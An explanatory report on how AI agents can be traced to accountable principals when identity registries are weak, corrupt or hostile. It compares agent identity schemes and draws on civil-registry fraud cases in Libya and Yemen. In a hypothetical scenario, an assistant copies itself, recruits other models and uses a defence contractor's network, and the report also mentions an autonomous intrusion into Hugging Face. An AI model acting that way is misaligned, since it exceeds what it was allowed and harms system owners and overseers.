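# Verifying who is behind an AI agent when identity authorities are unreliable or hostile

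## What it takes to trace an AI agent to someone who can answer for it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, such as buying goods, sending messages or signing up for services. Agents have no legal standing, so nobody can sue one. Researchers, companies and governments have therefore proposed tying each agent to a person or organisation whose identity someone has checked, so that a victim of fraud would know whom to pursue. Older institutions, such as passport offices, company registers and the certificate authorities that vouch for websites, do most of this checking. An agent's tie to its owner can be no more reliable than their records. In many countries these institutions are missing or corrupt, and some governments use them against their own citizens.

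Suppose a seller of laboratory pumps in Lisbon receives an order from an AI agent. The agent presents a digital statement that it buys for Norvane Trading, a company registered in another country, and asks for thirty days to pay. The seller ships €40,000 worth of pumps, but no money arrives. The delivery address turns out to be a rented storage unit, and nobody replies to the seller's letters. The seller now has to work out whom to sue.

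The *operator* is whoever runs the agent, perhaps someone with a laptop in a third country. The *principal* is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that has to answer for it, which on paper is Norvane. The operator and principal may or may not be the same. The *issuer* is the body that checked who Norvane was and issued a *credential*, a digital statement that carries the issuer's signature so that others can check it. The issuer did this by consulting a *registry*, here the company register of Norvane's home country. The *relying party* is the seller, who had to decide whether to accept the credential.

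The seller's own evidence is of limited use in tracing an agent. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence about a harmful agent is usually split between the victim, who has the messages, accounts and network traffic, and the company that hosts the AI model, which has logs tied to a customer account. The company has no efficient way to find the right session from an outsider's complaint. Their real-world example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. No one knew where the attack came from until the two investigations were connected. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers cause the same difficulty and that investigators can solve single cases by patient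 work, but they worry that agents can produce incidents faster than investigators can reconstruct them.

### Signatures and certificate chains

Most proposals for tracing agents rely on digital signatures. Software generates two linked numbers, called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one, according to the Digital Signature Standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

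To sign the pump order, the agent's software runs the text through a hash function, which condenses text of any length into a short number called a digest. Changing a single character of the order changes the digest. The software then computes the signature from the digest and the private key, and sends it with the order. The seller's software computes the digest of the order it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that digest.

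A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows why the test works. In this example, the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the order's digest is 4. To get the signature, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. The seller then computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the digest. If someone alters the order so that its digest becomes 5, the old signature still yields 4 and the check fails. The exponents 3 and 7 undo each other because 33 = 3 × 11, and 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can therefore work out the private key. Factoring 33 is easy, but real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody has a practical way to factor on today's computers.

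A valid signature proves that the signer held the private key matching a certain public key, but it doesn't identify the signer by name. A public-key certificate supplies a name. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity defines it as a document, signed with the private key of a certificate authority, that binds an identifier to a public key. To check the certificate, the seller needs the authority's public key and a reason to believe that it is the right one. Another authority can certify that key, and a further authority can certify the next, but the chain has to end at a *trust anchor*, a key that the relying party accepts without further proof, typically because it came built into a device or a browser. In a 2005 guide for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, Cooper writes that software must validate every certificate on the path up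 to the anchor before using the key in a certificate.

For the pump order, the seller's software would go through these steps:

1. Check the signature on the order with the agent's public key.
2. Check the credential that ties this key to Norvane, using the issuer's public key.
3. Check the certificate for the issuer's key, using the key of the authority above it.
4. Find that authority's key in the list of trust anchors already on the seller's computer.

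At each step the software also checks that the document has not expired and that nobody has revoked it. If every check passes, the seller knows that the documents are authentic, meaning that they come unaltered from the bodies that signed them, but not whether their contents are true. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2025) state in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for digital credentials, that verifying a credential does not establish the truth of its claims. Under the standard, relying parties decide which issuers they trust for which claims.

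The word "trusted" makes this easy to forget. In *Ten Risks of PKI* (public-key infrastructure, the system of authorities and certificates just described), Ellison and Schneier (2000) complained that when cryptographers call a certificate authority "trusted", they mean only that it handles its own private keys well. That doesn't mean anyone should rely on its certificates for a million-dollar purchase order. The same caution applies to an order for €40,000 of pumps.

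### Binding an agent to an identity

Tying an agent to a person or company is usually called *identity binding*. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define it as authenticating an identity and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to the way number plates and registries connect cars to drivers. The definition covers any legal entity with some responsibility for the agent, so a company could bind an agent to the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and the company itself.

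Chan and colleagues expect three benefits from binding. It would make misuse easier to punish. It would reassure people who deal with agents, much as identity checks on drivers reassure ride-hailing passengers. It would help courts apply existing law, for example by providing evidence that an agent made a contract for a particular principal. Binding also makes it harder to carry out a Sybil attack, in which one party obtains many identities to pose as many parties. They cite a US prosecution over a scheme in which one person took millions of dollars from the music service Spotify by generating music synthetically and setting up fake accounts to stream it.

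Binding identifies who is behind an agent, which is easily confused with identifying which agent acted. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call these the problems of "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human principal. Thick identity sorts AIs themselves into separate, lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law could reward or punish the right one. They imagine a household that lets an AI assistant improve its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which bring in models from other companies, and three months later the FBI arrives because one of these AIs used a defence contractor's network. Finding the person who set the offending AI to work is a problem of thin identity, while deciding whether the seventeen copies count as one actor or many is a problem of thick identity.

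Arbel and colleagues consider thick identity the more urgent problem because a careful owner often cannot foresee what an agent will do, and in those cases penalties aimed only at owners will prevent little. They may be right, but the seller in Lisbon wants €40,000 back, and an AI with no property cannot pay. Even their proposed remedy, a new kind of company that AIs would run and that could own property, must have identifiable human owners, so somebody would still have to check who those owners were.

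Tracing cannot depend on goodwill. Everyone who uses an agent risks liability for what it does, so even honest users have some reason to prefer that its acts be hard to trace back to them. Agents are also easy to disguise, because starting another copy of an AI model is far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company. That is a good reason to bind agents to people and companies, which are hard to create in large numbers, but it holds only as long as issuers don't give credentials to fake ones.

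### From the act to the person

Tracing the pump order requires linking the action to the agent, the agent to a named principal, and that principal to a real person or company. Cryptography can secure the first two links, but only the issuer can secure the third.

The signed order connects the action to the agent. A seller who kept it can show a court that whoever held the agent's private key placed that exact order. In practice the link is often weaker. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports survey figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services. A shared key narrows the action to a group of agents but does not identify the one that acted. For agents that sign nothing, Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive phrase where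 the agent will read it, such as an odd reference number in a support message, and asking the company that hosts the model to search its logs for the phrase within a narrow period. The method reliably found the session in their tests, but it does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. It also identifies only a customer account, so someone must still find out whose account it is.

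The credential connects the agent to Norvane's name. The issuer signed it, so changing the name would invalidate the signature. The issuer can also require Norvane to sign the credential request with its own key, which makes it harder for a stranger to attach an agent to the company. These protections depend on the private keys staying secret. Someone who steals the agent's key can place orders that no check can distinguish from genuine ones.

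Connecting the name to a person takes a separate process called *identity proofing*, which NIST divides into collecting information about the applicant, validating it and verifying that it belongs to the applicant. For Norvane, the issuer might collect a registration number and a director's passport. It would validate them by examining the documents and comparing them with the company register. It might then verify the director by comparing a live image of their face with the passport photograph. Signatures can help with parts of this process, such as checking that nobody has altered a digital document, but they cannot establish that Norvane's director exists. Suppose a fraudster bribed a clerk to enter an invented director in the register and holds a passport in that name. An honest issuer will then sign a false credential, and the seller's software will accept it at every step.

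Designers of agent identity systems acknowledge the division, but they tend to put it among their assumptions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for believing an agent's ID: the ID must arrive unaltered, come from its claimed author and belong to the agent that presents it, and the recipient must trust the author. The paper suggests existing technology, such as encrypted connections and signatures, for the first three. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that links actions to agents and agents to principals. One of its trust assumptions is that the state's identity service "correctly verifies legal identity" when it links them. This is reasonable in a description of a technical system, but it means the engineering cannot establish the principal's true name and has to be given it.

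### The argument for identity binding

The case for binding agents to verified identities comes down to four premises:

1. When an agent does harm, someone must answer for it.
2. Binding names that party.
3. The issuer's record of the party is true.
4. A court or other body can reach the party named.

If all four hold, the victim has somewhere to turn, and principals have a reason to keep their agents in order.

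Few people dispute that someone must answer for the harm an AI agent causes. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, suggests that settling liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. Arbel and colleagues doubt that punishing people is enough, but it may still be necessary.

Binding an agent to a named party does not settle who is responsible for what the agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses the term "legal attribution gap" for the law's present inability to determine, at the speed at which agents act, which legal person an agent acts for, whether that person had authority for the act and the legal capacity to perform it, and who is liable for the loss. Binding answers only the first of these questions. Norvane could reply that it had told the agent to buy nothing over €5,000, and a court would have to decide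 whether that matters. Norvane might also be what He and colleagues call a *straw principal*, a real, correctly named company that does not control the agent.

The truth of the issuer's record depends on identity proofing and the registry behind it. Discussions of technology most often pass over the last premise, that someone can reach the party named. Arbel and colleagues note that principals may be out of jurisdiction, dead, hard to locate or "judgment-proof", meaning they have nothing for a court to seize. Distance makes these problems worse, since Norvane's home courts may take years to act on a Portuguese judgment, or ignore it. A relying party abroad also need not grant an issuer *recognition*, meaning acceptance of its credentials, and He and colleagues found no mutual recognition agreements for agent identities in 2026.

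The main objection to binding is that it reduces people's privacy. Flanagan fears that identifiers for agents will let different services link one person's activities, so that a search for a new job or for medical care becomes part of a single profile. Chan and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that binding could enable doxxing (the malicious publication of someone's identity) and silence whistleblowers. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep the person's name private and reveal it when needed, but this safeguard depends on how reliable the intermediary is.

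Unreliable issuers threaten the premises about the record and about reach. Someone must still answer for harm, and a dishonest issuer can still put a name on a credential. But a registrar who sells entries makes the record false, and a government that shields a local firm can keep a correctly named principal beyond the reach of any court the seller can use. The seller in Lisbon cannot tell either case from an honest one by examining the credential, because it passes the same checks in every case.

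## The authorities that agent identity schemes rely on

Schemes for identifying AI agents multiplied in 2025 and 2026. They use much the same cryptography and differ mainly in their trust anchor, the authority they rely on. The anchor may be the system that assigns web addresses, a state, a company that keeps customer accounts, a chip maker, or an institution that checks people's papers before a blockchain records the result. The anchor determines what Norvane would have had to prove before its agent could order pumps. Several schemes would have required proof only of something easier to check than its legal name, such as control of a web address or possession of a particular chip.

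### Web domains

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties an agent to a domain name, the part of a web address that a company registers for itself. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes the current design. To enrol an agent, the company hosting it sends a registration authority the domain name, a version number, at least one address where others can reach the agent, and a certificate request. The authority then asks the company to place a particular value in the domain's records or on its web server, which only someone who controls the domain can do.

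The authority then obtains two certificates. An ordinary web certificate secures connections to the domain, and an identity certificate from a private certificate authority names the agent and its version. The registration also goes into a transparency log, a public record designed to let anyone detect later changes to its entries.

When the agent contacts another agent, it presents the identity certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The other agent chooses how thoroughly to check. A "bronze" check covers only the web certificate, "silver" compares that certificate with a fingerprint published in the domain's records, and "gold" also looks up the registration in the log. The registration authority can revoke a registration, and must do so when control of the domain passes to someone else.

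None of these checks covers the company's legal name. Courtney and colleagues introduce their design with the example of a payment agent told to wire $50,000 to a supplier. The agent cannot tell the supplier's real invoicing agent from one at a look-alike domain with a valid web certificate. Yet the minimum ANS registration requires the same proof of domain control as that certificate, so the owner of the look-alike domain could register too and pass even the gold check. ANS does not require the evidence that would expose the fake, such as a web certificate whose issuer has checked the organisation, or a company credential based on the Legal Entity Identifier, an international company code. The original paper, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), had the registration authority validate the legal entity behind each agent. In version 2 that check only raises the agent's score, probably because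 software can test control of a domain in seconds, while checking a company's papers takes longer.

Courtney and colleagues address bad issuers. Each entry in the transparency log (TL) records which registration authority (RA) handled it, so auditors can find everything a compromised one touched. The log's operator also publishes a digest of the whole log on an outside ledger, which prevents anyone from quietly deleting or backdating entries. But they concede that each component's ability to detect another's compromise "does not hold against collusion between the RA and TL operators", and the same organisation may run both.

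The overlap can go further in practice. GoDaddy, which sells domain names and employs the draft's first author, offers a service based on ANS. According to GoDaddy's *Discover Verified*, the company's own public certificate authority issues each agent's web certificate unless the agent's publisher supplies one. A relying party could therefore run several checks that all depend on GoDaddy. A registration's presence in a log also doesn't show that it is accurate.

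If a government seized Norvane's domain and registered its own agent there, the draft's rules would require the registration authority to revoke Norvane's registration, because a second operator had registered at a domain with an active agent. This rule makes sense when a company sells its domain, but here it would remove the rightful owner. The seller in Lisbon would see a valid agent at the usual address, but could discover the change by checking the log.

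The ANS specifications are still drafts under active development, according to *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the Agent Name Service website. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard. The announcement included statements of support from GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Salesforce and Cisco.

Web Bot Auth also relies on domain names, but only to tell websites which automated visitor has arrived. The operator of a bot or agent publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its own domain, signs each request to a website, and adds a line that points to the keys. The IETF working group's draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), replaced an individual draft, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), in late summer 2026.

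The website can check the signature itself or have Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, do it. An operator that wants Cloudflare's recognition signs its list of keys to prove ownership and registers the list's address with Cloudflare. To stay on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, a bot must identify itself honestly and avoid abusive behaviour, for example by keeping to a reasonable rate of requests, according to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*. The operator can withdraw a key, and Cloudflare can drop the operator. Websites need not depend on Cloudflare alone. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reported that Cloudflare's format lets them import keys from several registries at once.

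Agents that take orders from ordinary users carry the platform's signature, not the user's. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" as one whose infrastructure or remote browsing platform signs its requests. A signature on the pump order would have identified the company that rented out the browser. That company might know who Norvane was, but neither of Cloudflare's two conditions requires it to check.

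### National identity systems

A state can vouch for a principal's legal name, which a domain check cannot do. In 2026 China published seven national standards on connecting agents under the number GB/Z 185, where the Z marks them as voluntary guidance. The Chinese split-record identity system described by He and colleagues relies on the government's identity service for each principal's legal name. A relying party in Portugal could not check that name independently and would have no recognition agreement as a basis for accepting it.

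The European Union has gone further on recognition, but only for people and organisations. A 2024 law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that holds state-backed credentials, by the end of 2026. Public services that ask for electronic identification must accept wallets from any member state. The law has no separate category for AI agents, so an agent would have to show that a wallet's holder had delegated authority to it. If a wallet suffers a security breach, the member state that provided it must suspend it. This rule works when an honest government has a technical fault, but it offers less protection against a government that issues false identities on purpose, because the same government decides when to suspend the wallet.

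### Customer accounts and whose papers count

Identity checks by AI companies are meant to identify the customer whose account is behind an agent. When OpenAI introduced organisation verification for its developer service in April 2025, it asked for a government-issued ID from a supported country and let each ID verify one organisation every 90 days. In 2026, Anthropic began asking some users of its Claude models for a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie.

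In these checks, the customer shows identity papers to the AI company or its contractor once, and the agent carries no credential to show anyone else. The seller in Lisbon would not know that a check had taken place, could not verify its result, and would need the company's cooperation or a court order to learn the customer's name. Only the company can close the account. If the company made a mistake, or if the passport was genuine but had an invented name in it, nobody outside the company can notice.

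Payment networks give the relying party more to rely on. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives a registered agent a token to use in place of the customer's card number. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets an approved agent sign its requests to a merchant, much as Web Bot Auth does. The merchant or its payment company checks the token or signature. The network can withdraw its approval of an agent, and the bank that issued the card can cancel it. That bank checked the person behind the card when it opened the account.

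A merchant paid this way may never learn the principal's name and often doesn't need to, because it already has the money. The pump seller, however, shipped on thirty days' credit, so there was no card payment for a network to approve.

Customer checks also let private companies decide which identity documents to accept. OpenAI accepts an ID only if it comes from a country where the company offers its developer service. Such lists reflect sanctions, local law and commercial plans, not the honesty of each country's passport office. As a result, a programmer with a genuine passport from an unsupported country cannot verify an organisation, even though someone may well be able to do so with a passport obtained by bribing a clerk in a supported country.

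Checking companies can handle only some types of document, which further limits who can be verified. Someone from a supported country whose only identity document is a refugee travel document will fail if the software has no model of that document to compare it with. Honest people excluded in this way have a reason to borrow someone else's verified account, which would then identify the wrong person.

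Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused service to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in regions it does not support, such as China. To apply this rule, it has to find out who owns a customer, so it relies on company registers and what owners have chosen to declare in them.

### Hardware

Hardware schemes try to make identities expensive. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying agents to physical security chips. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that signs with a secret key it does not release. The chip's manufacturer certifies that the key is genuine. To enrol, the agent's machine proves to a company called a registrar that it holds such a key. The registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate and sends a fingerprint of the key to a single worldwide registry, which rejects any fingerprint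 it already has. Someone who wants a thousand identities at the highest level of assurance therefore needs about a thousand chips. The scheme also admits agents without special hardware at the lowest level, where that limit does not apply.

After enrolment, the agent presents a token signed by its registrar and proof that it holds the enrolled key. The relying party checks both. No one can revoke the identity itself, but its holder can use another enrolled chip to disable the link to a lost one, and a relying party can stop accepting a registrar's tokens.

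The scheme makes a Sybil attack more expensive, but it does not identify the principal behind an agent. Drake designed it for non-human entities, with human operators "accommodated but not required". If a registrar collects an operator's contact details, the central record does not include them. Under this scheme, the seller could recognise Norvane's agent if it returned under the same identity and warn others about it, but would still not know whom to sue.

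Drake acknowledges that a dishonest registrar can invent fingerprints for chips that do not exist, and that the registry will accept them because they don't match any existing entry. The central check for duplicates "does not bound the damage from a dishonest Registrar", Drake writes. Drake proposes accreditation, audits and removal of the registrar's right to issue tokens. Relying parties can also weigh a registrar's country, legal accountability and past incidents before accepting its tokens, but this leaves them to research issuers themselves. The draft sets no limit on how often a manufacturer may certify a new key for the same chip, so chip makers need watching too.

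According to the draft, a court order that ends a registrar's accreditation would stop its tokens for every agent it serves, and each agent would have to move to another registrar. Drake argues that such an order at least cannot single out one agent.

The central registry is a harder problem. In the May 2026 version, Drake warned that a captured or unresponsive governing body would degrade the whole shared system, and advised anyone who wanted maximum decentralisation to use a namespace run by a single organisation. The October version drops that option and allows only one working registry, because a second could give the same chip a second identity. Because everyone then depends on one operator, Drake proposes keeping copies of the data in escrow so that a successor could take over.

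The latest draft is dated 27 October 2026 and has experimental status. Its listed registrar, 1id.com, is in beta and belongs to Drake, and the same project hosts the trial versions of the registry and the governance site. The separation of powers that the design relies on has therefore mostly not been put into practice yet.

### Faces and blockchain records

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme meant to tie each agent to one person. The user first gets a credential from an institution approved to check identities, then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement to be true without revealing the data behind it. The proof can show, for example, that the user holds a valid credential and is not under sanctions, without giving a name. A program on a blockchain checks the proof and creates an entry for the user. (A blockchain is a shared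 record that many computers keep and no single one can rewrite.) The user adds agents to that entry and stores a numerical template of their own face in each agent's settings.

When the agent deals with a stranger, it presents further proofs that its owner's face activated it, that its settings match the blockchain record, and that it ran the registered program. The agent also presents a credential, signed by the user, that lists what it may do. The stranger checks all of this against the blockchain. The user can deregister an agent, but its history remains.

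For the face check, software turns each image into a list of 128 numbers. It compares the new list *c* with the stored list *s* by computing

(*c* · *s*) / (‖*c*‖ ‖*s*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. Identical lists score 1, and the check succeeds if the score reaches a set threshold. On an ordinary laptop, Lin and colleagues needed 15 seconds to produce the proof of a match and a few milliseconds to verify it.

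The proof shows that two lists of numbers are similar, but not that a camera has just recorded one of them. Unless the device's hardware prevents it, an operator who can read the stored template could also submit it as the new image and get a perfect similarity score of 1. Lin and colleagues recognize that their proofs cannot guarantee that outside data is authentic. They address this for data from web servers with the help of the server's certificate, but their design has no such certificate for cameras.

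Enrolment, as described, leaves another gap. The user's own device records the face, and nobody compares it with the photograph on the document that the institution checked. One person could therefore pass the document check while another enrols their own face.

Lin and colleagues write that the system gives its guarantees "without centralized trust infrastructure". That is true of the record-keeping, but enrolment depends on an approved institution, and their account of it does not consider a dishonest one. If the institution vouches for an invented person, the blockchain will keep the false entry permanently. Replacing names with proof of personhood, which certifies only that each member is a distinct human, would still require trusting whoever does the enrolling.

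### What the relying party sees when the authority fails

The table compares what happens under each scheme if its authority vouches for something false, shuts down, or comes under the control of someone else, such as a government.

| Scheme and its authority | The authority vouches falsely | It shuts down | Someone seizes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service: domain system and registration authority | A valid certificate and log entry for the wrong party | Certificates that work until they expire | A valid agent at the usual address; the log may show the change |
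| Web Bot Auth: platform's domain and Cloudflare's list | A valid signature from the platform, with no sign of its customer | Signatures that it can no longer check | Valid signatures made with the new controller's keys |
| National identity system: the state | A valid credential in a false name | Credentials whose current status nobody can confirm | Valid credentials from whoever now runs the system |
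| AI company account: the company's identity check | Nothing, because the record is private | Nothing, and investigators may lose the record | Nothing, though the new controller can read the record |
| Agent payments: card network and bank | An approved agent, and perhaps a payment that the cardholder later disputes | Payments that fail | Approvals and refusals that the new controller chooses |
| Agent Identity Registry: chip maker, registrar and registry | A valid token for a chip that may not exist | Tokens that expire and stop until the agent changes registrar | Valid tokens for whichever agents the new controller favours |
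| Binding Agent ID: approved institution | A valid proof and a permanent record for an invented person | Existing records, but no new users from that institution | Valid proofs for anyone the new controller approves |

A shutdown is the easiest failure to notice because something stops working. False vouching looks like normal operation in every row of the table, at least until a customer complains or a payment bounces. Seizure is nearly as hard to detect. The ANS log helps because it records changes publicly, but a recorded change of owner could also be an ordinary sale, so the relying party also needs to know something about the owner.

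### NIST's project

The US government has started work on common standards for agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed in February that a NIST centre build a working demonstration of how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. It would cover telling agents apart from people, controlling what agents can access, linking each agent to the user it acts for, logging its actions and tracking the data it used. One candidate standard is OAuth, which lets a program use part of someone's account without their password. They also asked the public how to link an agent's identity to a human's, and how to keep people from later denying what they had authorised.

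The project covers only agents inside organisations, where the organisation has more control over what the agents do. "External agents from untrusted sources" are outside the first effort, though later rounds could include public-facing agents. Starting with internal agents is sensible, since an employer already knows its staff and can act as its own issuer. But this scope excludes cases like that of the seller in Lisbon, whose problem was an agent from outside.

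The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference talk on 10 November. At that point the demonstration was still a plan, which NIST had shaped using the comments.

The question of which issuers to trust did come up in a separate NIST consultation on agent security. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) argues that many of the risks come from poor management of trust, such as organisations entering lists of acceptable keys by hand, and not from weak encryption. It recommends shared frameworks that distribute signed information about trust anchors and limit what each issuer may vouch for. It also recommends that software reject a credential when a check against the framework fails, instead of falling back on an old key.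 The seller's computer could then reject credentials from Norvane's issuer as soon as the framework had removed it, but somebody would first have to discover that the issuer was dishonest.

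## Five ways an issuing authority can fail

Issuers can be unreliable in several ways, and a remedy for one fault can fail to fix another or even make it worse. Removing a dishonest issuer from a list of acceptable ones can protect the seller in Lisbon from invented directors, but it doesn't help an honest trader whom no office will register. A passport office that demands more documents will let through fewer impostors but turn away more people who lost their papers in a war.

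A failing issuer can do three kinds of damage. In a *false acceptance*, a relying party accepts a credential that names the wrong person or an invented one. In a *false rejection*, a person cannot prove who they are. In an *exposure*, a credential or the records behind it reveal someone to people who may harm them.

| Failure | What happens | Usual result | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
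| Absence | No office registers people, or none that they can reach or afford | False rejection | People without documents |
| Carelessness | The office makes mistakes or records whatever applicants tell it | False acceptance, some false rejection | Relying parties, and people whose details are wrong |
| Corruption | Staff break the rules to sell genuine documents with false contents | False acceptance | Relying parties, taxpayers, and honest holders who come under suspicion |
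| Deceit | The issuer's leaders create false identities to fool outsiders | False acceptance | Relying parties abroad, and anyone whose name the issuer borrows |
| Hostility | The issuer denies, cancels or tracks identities to harm people | False rejection, exposure | The people it identifies or refuses |

An outsider can easily mistake one failure for another, so it helps to ask what would fix the problem. A new office would help people whose district has none, but not people whom the existing office turns away because of their ethnicity. Training can fix carelessness but not corruption, because a clerk who sells entries already knows the rules. A victim can report a corrupt clerk to a prosecutor. But when a government creates a false identity, for instance by giving a spy a genuine passport in an invented name, there is little point in reporting it to that government. The government can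 also make all its records agree, which is harder for a clerk working alone.

### People without documents

More than 800 million people, about one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. That figure, based on 2024 data, is down from 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. More than half are children whose births nobody registered. Nearly all adults in most regions now have identification, but only about 80% do in sub-Saharan Africa, and fewer than 70% do in nine countries there. About 41% of adults without identification say they cannot buy a SIM card, which cuts them off from mobile payments.

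UNICEF's *Birth registration steadily increases worldwide, but 150 million children still ‘invisible’* (2024), the latest global count of unregistered births, covers only children under five. Some 150 million of them, or 23%, had no birth registration, and over 50 million more were registered but had no certificate. Maksud, of UNICEF, put 90 million of the unregistered children in sub-Saharan Africa, with the largest number in Eastern Africa. Africanews's *UNICEF says birth registration improving but millions of children remain invisible* (2024) gives registration rates of 88% in Southern Africa, 63% in Western Africa, and 41% in both Eastern and Middle Africa. The World Bank uses UNICEF's registration rates to estimate how many children lack identification, so adding its total to UNICEF's would count many children twice.

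Where few people register births, birth certificates may be weak evidence. Most Yemenis don't register births, marriages, divorces or deaths when they happen, according to the U.S. State Department's *Reciprocity and Civil Documents by Country*, a guide to foreign documents for visa applications. Someone who needs a birth certificate years later can get one from the civil registry, which fills it in from what the applicant says, or can get a court judgment based on witnesses. The witnesses may not have seen the birth, and the court doesn't check their testimony. Most of the certificates may well be true, but the State Department considers both certificates and judgments no more reliable than a sworn statement.

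### Forged families in Libya

Libya's civil register has an office in most towns, and some of its staff have helped outsiders get registered. Each family has a record in the register, and each citizen needs a national number to get a passport, a public job or state grants. A clerk can therefore create citizens on paper by entering an invented family or adding a stranger to a real one.

Investigators have looked for such entries since 2017, partly by comparing the register with the separate database of national numbers and with paper files. In 2022 Attorney General Al-Siddiq Al-Sour announced that they had found 88,819 false national numbers, according to The Libya Observer's *Libyan Attorney General reveals forgery national ID numbers*. They were also investigating how 48,000 numbers had gone to non-Libyans. Al-Sour said that 11,823 of 1.9 million family registrations (about 0.6%) were proven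 forgeries, as Libya Update reported in *Libyan family registrations reached 1900000 including more than 11000 forged registrations*.

One fabricated family record can produce several official identities. In Tripoli, prosecutors accuse a foreigner of conspiring with two registry employees to fabricate such a record and obtain 19 national numbers. According to Libyan Express' *Libya detains foreign national over forged identity*, the numbers led to Libyan passports and state benefits, and the suspect also took a public job and voted. In Surman, west of Tripoli, forged family records gave 63 foreigners national numbers, and they drew family grants from 2012 to 2025, according to Libya Security Monitor's *Scandal over civil registry fraud as Attorney General announces several investigations* (2025). The east of the politically divided country has the same problem. The Attorney General's Office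 suspended 251 numbers in Tobruk in April 2026, as Alwasat reported in *Attorney General's Office orders the suspension of 251 forged national ID numbers* (2026). These reports describe collusion but don't give a price for a false Libyan identity.

The clean-up has been slower than official statements suggest. In December 2025 Al-Sour declared the register's data "completely purified", though the work would continue for years, according to Libya Update's *Securing the Civil Registry system completely* (2025). Eleven months later Khalifa Ashour, of the same office, told the Egyptian newspaper فيتو that prosecutors still suspected forgery in 34,000 entries, each standing for a family of perhaps three to five people (*الاشتباه في تزوير 34 ألف قيد بالأحوال المدنية في ليبيا*, 2026). That would make 102,000 to 170,000 people, though investigators may clear some.

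The same authorities refuse full registration to families who have lived in Libya for generations. The Tuareg, a historically nomadic people of the Sahara, missed the censuses of 1954 and 1964, and officials later put many of them on provisional registers. An activist told Hadjer (*Stateless in Libya*, 2026) that this affected about 14,000 families in 2005 and 16,000 to 17,000 today. Their temporary numbers give them access to some healthcare and schooling, but they cannot vote or get a passport. They also cannot register a marriage, because a 2020 Justice Ministry circular requires a national number, according to the rights group Aman Against Discrimination (2025).

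Corruption and exclusion can occur in the same town. Ubari, in south-west Libya, has a large Tuareg community, many of whom cannot get national numbers. *The Battle of National Numbers* (Libya Update, 2026) reports that 225 Malians got them through fraudulent transfers of family records from Ubari to two other towns. For a bank, an entry in the register is still decent evidence of who someone is, since investigators have proved only a small share of entries to be forged, but a missing entry is poor evidence that an applicant is an impostor.

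### Rival registries in Yemen

Until 2015 a central office in Yemen's capital, Sana'a, ran the civil registry for the whole country. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls Sana'a, kept the office, its database and its supply of blank cards. The internationally recognised government set up its own head office in Aden. Its branches still needed approval and materials from Sana'a to issue traditional identity cards, according to *Ensuring Inclusive Access* (2025), guidance from the Global Protection Cluster, a network of aid organisations. In 2024 the government began to replace those cards with a biometric one, which stores the holder's fingerprints and face on a chip and does not depend on Sana'a.

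Abroad, whether the issuer of a Yemeni document had the authority to issue it matters more than whether the document is true. The State Department accepts passports issued in Sana'a before 2015 but not later ones, which it says no competent authority issued. Consular officers decide case by case on later passports from Taiz, a governorate divided between the Houthis and the recognised government. That government had itself declared Houthi travel documents invalid, according to Saba's *'Passports issued by Houthis invalid', Passports and Immigration Dept. confirms* (2019).

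A Sana'a passport that gives its holder's real name doesn't quite fit any of the five failures. The issuing office exists and may have checked the holder carefully. But the United States refuses the holder just as it would someone with no passport, so for travel there, the effect is the same as having no issuing office.

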